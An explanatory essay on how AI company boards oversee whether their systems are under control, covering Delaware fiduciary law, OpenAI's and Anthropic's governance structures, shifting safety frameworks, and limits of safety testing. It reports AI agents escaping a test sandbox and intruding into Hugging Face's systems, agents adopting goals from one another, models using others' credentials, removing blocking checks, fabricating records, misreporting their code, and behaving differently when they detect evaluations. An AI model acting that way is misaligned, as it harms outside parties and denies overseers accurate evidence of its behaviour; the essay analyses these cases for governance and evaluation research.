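# Corporate governance failures in AI companies: when a board cannot verify that its systems are under control

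## Who answers for the control of AI systems in a company

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies through which a company's owners, directors and executives decide what it does and answer for the results. In a company that develops artificial intelligence, the board of directors, which is legally responsible for overseeing the company and its executives, must answer for whether the company's AI systems are under control. Directors do not build or test AI models. Executives tell them that a model is safe, or that it cannot reach the outside world, and sometimes show them the evidence. Such a statement, together with the evidence for it, is an assurance, and it can be wrong even when the executives who give it believe it.

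On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, wrote that its tests of models' hacking ability "run in a highly isolated environment". The same statement disclosed that models under test had left that environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, the models were running commands on Hugging Face's machines on July 11. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. An alert went off at OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20 its investigators connected the two events. OpenAI therefore learned of its models' intrusion nine days after it happened and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

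### What developers run and what they publish

The models in that episode were working as agents, which are AI models that have tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and carry out a task over many steps by themselves. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent may already have acted.

Developers evaluate agents in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep whatever happens inside it from affecting anything outside. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that restrict the code a model can run and, for some tasks, have no internet access. The July sandbox had one permitted opening, for installing software, and the agents got out through it.

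Much of what a developer runs never reaches the public. Internal use means running a model inside the company for research, training or testing, before a release or without one. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Internal use can also have fewer safeguards than public use. OpenAI had not extended its product safeguards to all its internal evaluations, and it had deliberately left some of them off in these tests to measure the models' full capabilities.

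Outsiders learn about developers' safety practices mostly from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes that model's tests and safeguards. A model that stays inside the company therefore normally has no system card, which can leave the public knowing least about the models that run with the fewest safeguards.

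### What directors do, and whom they depend on

Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* makes a corporation's board responsible for managing the business or directing the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law matters here. In practice, the people the board directs do nearly all of the work. Executives hire the researchers, set the budgets and decide which model to train and when to test it. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is supposed to find out whether the executives are doing their jobs.

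Directors often serve part-time and have demanding work elsewhere. In October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Boards can also include managers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on its board, and its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it.

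A director owes the company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of someone who looks after other people's affairs. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, explains that the duty exists because stockholders put up the money and bear the risk, but directors manage the company. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides the duty into care and loyalty. Care roughly means getting informed before deciding and paying attention afterwards. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its stockholders rather than for oneself. Delaware's courts have derived a further duty of oversight from the duty of loyalty. A law firm's article on Mondaq describes it as a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system of monitoring and reporting, though the bar for holding a director liable is high.

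Delaware law does not require directors to check everything personally. It protects a director who relies, reasonably and in good faith, on what the company's officers report. The open legal casebook H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* explains that nobody can expect directors to verify every detail. But the rule works well only if someone below the board has done the verifying. In most companies the executives know how the product behaves, and the board worries about whether they will be candid. In an AI company the executives may not know. A director who had asked on July 15 whether OpenAI's tests were contained might well have heard an honest yes, since OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble, so some of the information that would have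 changed the answer was already inside the company.

Branch (2026), who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, makes a similar complaint about legislators in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Branch argues that Congress has long assumed that developers can see what their systems are capable of and can control the environments they run in, and that this assumption no longer holds. One breach is weak evidence for a conclusion about the whole industry, but boards do seem to make the same assumption when they accept an executive's report.

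### Company forms

Directors of an ordinary corporation ultimately work for stockholder value, but the two developers most relevant to this subject have chosen a different arrangement.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware Code's *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024), it should also operate in a responsible and sustainable manner. Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the particular public benefit in its charter. The statute gives no formula for the balancing, and for years judges offered little guidance either. The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors on July 29, 2026,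 according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic were both PBCs by then.

OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which has no owners. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, under the October 2025 arrangement the Foundation holds 26% of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, but controls it through special rights to appoint all of its directors and replace them at any time. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety practices at both bodies. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that, under a condition set by Delaware's attorney general, the Group's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all on questions of safety and security.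 Transformer also noted that the two boards were then almost identical, so most of the people overseeing the Group also sat on its board.

Anthropic has a purpose trust, whose trustees manage property to achieve a purpose, whereas trustees ordinarily manage it for the benefit of particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Under the design Anthropic sets out in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees with no financial interest in the company elect a majority of its directors through a special class of stock. A vacancy can leave the trust with a majority of the seats but not of the serving directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted four of the seven seats as the trust's in October 2026, but one of the four was vacant, so the trust had chosen three of the six serving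 directors.

Anthropic has since gone public, and its shares began trading on November 19 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a director over the founders' objection. Google and Meta develop their models inside conventional corporations, with no nonprofit or trust above the board.

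These forms determine who picks the directors and what the directors may consider, but they don't give the directors any more information. A director whom a trustee appoints, and who has no money at stake, reads the same briefing as the rest of the board.

### Three meanings of "under control"

When a board hears that "the system is under control", this could mean that the model follows its instructions, that the company could stop it, or that the company would notice if it departed from its instructions. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

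The evidence that a model does what it is told has to be a record of its behaviour over many tasks, including impossible ones and ones where cheating is rewarded, in conditions close to those in which the company will run it. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A director who saw only the ChatGPT result would have learned very little about how the same model behaves in a laboratory test without those instructions and that software. It also matters whose instructions a model follows, since OpenAI found that agents had adopted goals from one another rather than from anyone at the company.

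Evidence that the company could stop a model would be a named person with the authority to halt a run, a technical means that works, and a timed drill. A model's good behavior is not such evidence, because nobody has had to try stopping it. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on July 19, so the means existed, but the rules around them needed work. The repairs it listed included clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Ending a run at OpenAI also does not clean up another company's servers. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity there before OpenAI got in touch.

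To assess the claim that the company would notice misbehaviour, a board needs to know which activity the monitors watch, how much deliberately planted misbehaviour they catch, and how long an alert takes to reach a person. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, covered many of its main training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the models' breach of Hugging Face. In early July, "We monitor our models" would have been a fair summary for a board, but it would have left out this gap. OpenAI has since estimated that the monitors it had in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate deserves some discount, because while reviewing the incident OpenAI improved its monitoring of exactly the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the August monitors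 may have benefited from hindsight.

A company's power to stop an AI system is useful only if the company notices that something is wrong. Between July 11 and July 19, OpenAI could presumably have ended the runs at any moment, but it did not know that it should. Similarly, a clean record is evidence of control only if the monitors are working, because a board would receive the same empty list of incidents if they were off.

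### The stages of an assurance

An assurance usually starts as a promise, in a safety framework or a public statement, about what the company will test and what it will do with the results. Staff then test, as well as their methods allow, whether a model has a dangerous capability, whether the sandbox contains it and whether the monitors work. The promise may cover more than staff know how to measure, which leaves a gap from the start between what the company has promised and what it can verify.

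When an employee notices an AI system doing something odd, the warning has to reach someone with the authority to stop it. This process, called escalation, can fail even when nobody hides anything. For instance, the person who noticed the behavior may work on a different team from the person who would have understood it.

Executives then decide what the board hears, and in how much detail. OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their effects, and a week later that it would take the finished review to the committee. Such briefings are useful, but they come after a problem has been discovered. A harder test of a reporting system is what directors learn while executives still believe all is well.

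Once the board has a report, it can accept the assurance, ask for better evidence, order a halt or replace the people in charge. Its options in practice depend on the company's charter and how much a halt would cost.

The last stage is an outside check by a regulator, court, auditor or independent evaluator. Its usefulness depends a great deal on who sets the scope. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the July breach, and they published 91 pages on it. But the request covered only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fall within that week. By OpenAI's own chronology, however, a team inside the company had seen some of the behaviour in late May, and the alert that uncovered the breach came on July 19. The analysis period therefore includes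 what the agents did but excludes most of what the company's staff noticed, missed and passed on, which is the part relevant to governance.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

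## What developers have promised, and how the promises changed

Outsiders can't judge a developer's behaviour without knowing what it promised to do. The wording of a promise also largely determines whether they could notice a breach. Developers' safety promises fall into roughly three kinds: promises about results, promises about process, and conditional promises.

A promise about results says what a system will or won't do, such as that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Anyone can show that such a promise has been broken by producing one counterexample, but nobody can show that it has been kept, because a model that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one. Developers have become careful about making these promises. In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company commits to maintaining its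 protections against chemical and biological misuse and expects them to work, but adds that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

In a process promise, the developer promises to take some step, such as testing a model before release. A typical example is in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), where the companies undertake to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". It is easy to check whether a report came out, but much harder to check whether the tests in it were any good. The words "significant", "public" and "within scope" also leave the company a lot of say over which models count.

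A conditional promise states what a developer will do if something happens, usually if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. METR, one of the two organisations that later analysed the July breach, helped develop the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. An outsider would have to know that the condition had been met to catch a breach, but the company runs the tests, interprets them and announces the result. A developer can therefore keep its promise indefinitely by never declaring that a threshold has been crossed. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

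### Seoul, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The broadest set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, signatories are expected to manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it.

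Under the strongest of the Seoul promises, each company sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, the promise has little content until the company writes them down. The signatories therefore also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

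The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm. A model that reaches "High" in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

In the same revision, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it may do so only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective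 level.

Suppose a careless developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. If every rival had a similar clause without the last condition, they could all drop to the same level. The condition prevents this by requiring a company to stay more protective than the careless developer, but a company could meet it with very few safeguards. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the requirement that overall risk must not increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. An outsider could easily check only whether OpenAI announced the adjustment.

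Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version's Critical level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. A year later, OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for specific regulatory obligations. OpenAI apparently had less freedom to leave the subject out of this document than out of its voluntary framework.

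The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is changing its Preparedness Framework again and that its most capable training runs must now use a new form of monitoring, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Rules that mostly govern release were a poor fit for the July breach, which happened during testing.

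Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published four versions of its framework since May 17, 2024, most recently version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Its promises are cautiously worded. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) "aims to address" severe risks, and the company's web page, *Frontier safety*, promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed a stricter security standard but called the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement. Version 3.1 was also the only version that Google DeepMind published without a press release, so its changes were public but could easily go unnoticed.

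### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind on September 19, 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required stricter ones as models became more capable. The company wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The "and/or" was unfortunate because a loose reading would let Anthropic delay a release while it kept training a larger model internally, though defenders answered that the policy set separate conditions for training and for deployment.

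The pledge always included an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

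Some smaller revisions also mattered. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, saying that capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. On May 14, 2025, it changed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to withstand any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it met a security standard that it had just made easier.

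Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed the pause pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the thresholds. Easy biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The argument underlying all three reasons was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

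Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, also wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old pledge put pressure on the risk assessment itself, a reason for the change that bears more directly on what directors hear. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, at great cost, so everyone had an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure. If he is right, a strict conditional promise can make the evidence worse because the company takes the promise seriously.

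The remaining commitment to pause is in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race, because no company has a clear lead and a single competitor that cannot make that argument rules out the second condition. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies".

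Whether a model is "highly capable" depends on a threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic has revised too. In version 3.4, models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. A doubled rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the effective scale of AI training grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times, or by 9 × 9 = 81 times at the doubled rate. Anthropic specified in July 2026 that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools had greatly sped up research but other factors had slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This makes some sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but an outsider would have to estimate how fast research would have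 gone without the tools, with little evidence to use.

Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections in version 3.0. Williams and Freund say it changed its starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals lagged, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In effect, Anthropic replaced a conditional promise that outsiders could hardly verify with promises about process that they can partly verify. They can see whether a report arrives on time, but Anthropic still writes it, chooses most of the redactions and grades its own progress.

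### Promises that developers are said to have missed

Promises with deadlines are the easiest to check. By signing the Seoul commitments, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. On February 10, 2025, it published a draft, which applied to unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published a finished framework in August 2025.

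Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google had pledged to the White House in 2023 to report on significant public releases, and critics said it had broken both that pledge and its Seoul commitments. Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It later maintained that it was honouring its public commitments. But the public could already use the model in March, and if a developer may call a widely available model experimental, it can postpone its reports for as long as it likes.

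OpenAI's best-known disputed promise concerned computing power. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to this share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This differed from the original promise, which was for research on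 one problem, because "safety efforts" could include the filters on ChatGPT. The original promise was also open to dispute, because OpenAI never said how much of the 20% was due in which year.

Developers had also fallen behind on an earlier promise to governments. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

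In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The delay was trivial, and few companies publish such a list at all, but Anthropic then relaxed two of the requirements it had missed. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and dropped the requirement for a numerical safety margin because nobody could measure one with confidence.

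### Whether a promise binds if its author can rewrite it

Critics of Anthropic's revision concluded that a promise binds nobody if its author may rewrite it. The complaint has some force because people had relied on the promise. In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who had long questioned Anthropic's staff about the policy, recounts that employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound them to a mast. When one sceptic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were very clear and that the sceptic could not have read the document. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the policy drew its lines, not claiming that they would never move. thezvi concludes that Anthropic now has only statements of intent. Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. Although the text always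 allowed revision, he holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it did not.

Karnofsky replies that a promise can change behaviour even if it can be broken. Protecting Anthropic's models against users who try to get around the safeguards took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have reached its present standard without something much like the policy. Once leadership had publicly declared the goal, anyone who endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, and he isn't sure the goal deserved all the effort it got. But outsiders can test these protections by attacking them, so the claim does not rest only on his word.

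Anthropic's promise seems to have influenced the company while it could keep the promise without much difficulty, so "binds nobody" looks too strong. But the promise stopped constraining the company before it could force a long pause, the situation in which a board would have needed it most.

Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused when it fell short. It could have kept the pledge and used the exit, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer. Even the critics largely agree, and thezvi writes that breaking a commitment officially and in advance shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. This seems right, but it is a low bar, because a company that honestly announces it will not keep its last promise still gives people little reason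 to believe its next one.

Under METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, a developer that used such an exit was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities explicitly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the thresholds in question, so it never had to make this disclosure. As a partial substitute, Version 3.4 requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway.

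Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading developer would pause or slow down significantly on the basis of such a policy. In August, however, OpenAI said that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One reason was that Astra might reach the Critical level, so the framework probably played some part. But OpenAI had also just discovered that its models had attacked another company, and it is hard to say whether the threshold would have led to the pauses without that discovery.

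The strength of a promise also depends on who must agree to change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The trust cannot veto it, and Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Requiring the trust's consent, or several months' notice, would be a small burden in ordinary times and would make it harder to rewrite a promise just when it becomes difficult to keep. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would be easy to make, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. Some laws now penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives a promise more force while it stands, but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend promising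 less.

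## What a developer can measure about its own systems

Most of the promises in a safety framework depend on test results, and a safety test establishes less than people tend to assume. It shows whether a model did a particular thing, in the cases that the testers tried and under the conditions they set. When an executive tells the board that a model "does not attack other systems", somebody has turned a record of past runs into a claim about future ones. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, the company concedes that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies. (Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends.)

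### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent, so that what happens in one has no effect on the others. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record never proves that p is zero, but it does make high values of p implausible. The usual convention is to find the p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

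(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is very close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose staff run a model 3,000 times and it never misbehaves. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 runs. If the company runs 30,000 agents at once on its internal platform and each does one task, the clean record is still consistent with about 30 of them misbehaving. If each does ten tasks a day, it is consistent with about 300 incidents a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 30,000, staff would need 90,000 clean runs.

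The true rate may be far below the upper bound. But results that sound very different can have similar bounds. One failure in 3,000 runs, rather than none, raises the upper bound only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. The single failure does prove that the behaviour can occur, and a board would probably react to it much more strongly than to a result with no failures.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If their monitors catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

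The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the 3,000 runs were really 100 groups of 30 agents, that the agents in each group could exchange messages, and that misbehaviour by one would spread to the rest. Staff would then have only 100 independent observations, and the bound would be 3% of groups. Among 30,000 agents in groups of the same size, up to 30 groups, or 900 agents, could misbehave, instead of 30 agents. OpenAI found after the July breach that agents had adopted goals from one another, so something like this can happen. Testing agents alone provides even less evidence about how they behave together.

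Test cases also have to resemble real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, warns that ordinary test results may correlate poorly with behaviour after release and may miss kinds of misbehaviour that are new in the latest model. OpenAI had an example within weeks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This response seems sensible, but a million clean runs on the old tests would not have helped, because those tests did not include the situations in which the model failed.

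OpenAI broadens its tests in two ways. In a simulated deployment, staff take real conversations, remove identifying details and let a new model continue them. If the model is an agent, another model simulates its tools' responses. OpenAI also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such an audit can find failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing, but a board cannot use it to estimate how often they happen, because the auditors search for them deliberately.

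### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, detects 90% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it detects. In 3,000 test runs, it will fail to detect about 300 and misbehave in about three of those. The testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If the model detects every test, they will measure a rate of zero however many runs they do.

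In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that models' awareness of being tested had only become a practical problem that year. Hobbhahn said Apollo first saw a model remark, unprompted, on being in a test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did so in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. The published summary of the talk gives a figure of 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The two figures come from different models, so they are weak evidence about how fast awareness grows.

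Researchers also changed models' awareness of being tested, to see whether it affected their behaviour as well as their remarks. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Some of the models' good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, and a developer could not count on that behaviour outside tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning that it comes across while working. All six models did worse in the test, although one would expect a model to behave better when tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged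 from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The explanation may be that the models often misjudged what the test was for. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model that takes a warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions directly. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one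 developer. However, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the test as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety.

A developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because even the direction of the error depends on what the model infers. The tests still provide some information, since OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A board could reasonably rely on such a test to learn whether a new model is worse than the last one, but could rely on it much less to estimate how often that model will misbehave.

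A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the model in a coding environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions included an extra line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and covers a single environment. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's explanation.

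peralice had first noticed that Fable 5.2 cheated remarkably little across a larger benchmark, and on a quick reading took the remaining cases for errors by the automated grader. On closer inspection the grader was right, and the model had misreported what its own code did. It also cheated on a separate task that was not designed as a trap. Someone who saw only the benchmark average would have thought the problem nearly solved.

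Chinese developers have this problem too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

All of these rates depend on what models write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss cases where the model recognizes a test and acts on that without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review, cites Anthropic's Mythos as a model that behaved as if aware of a test without any sign of this in its reasoning. So the measured rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Researchers can look for awareness in a model's internal activity, keep information about tests out of the training data, or make tests more realistic. But OpenAI warns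 that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

### One model, three scores

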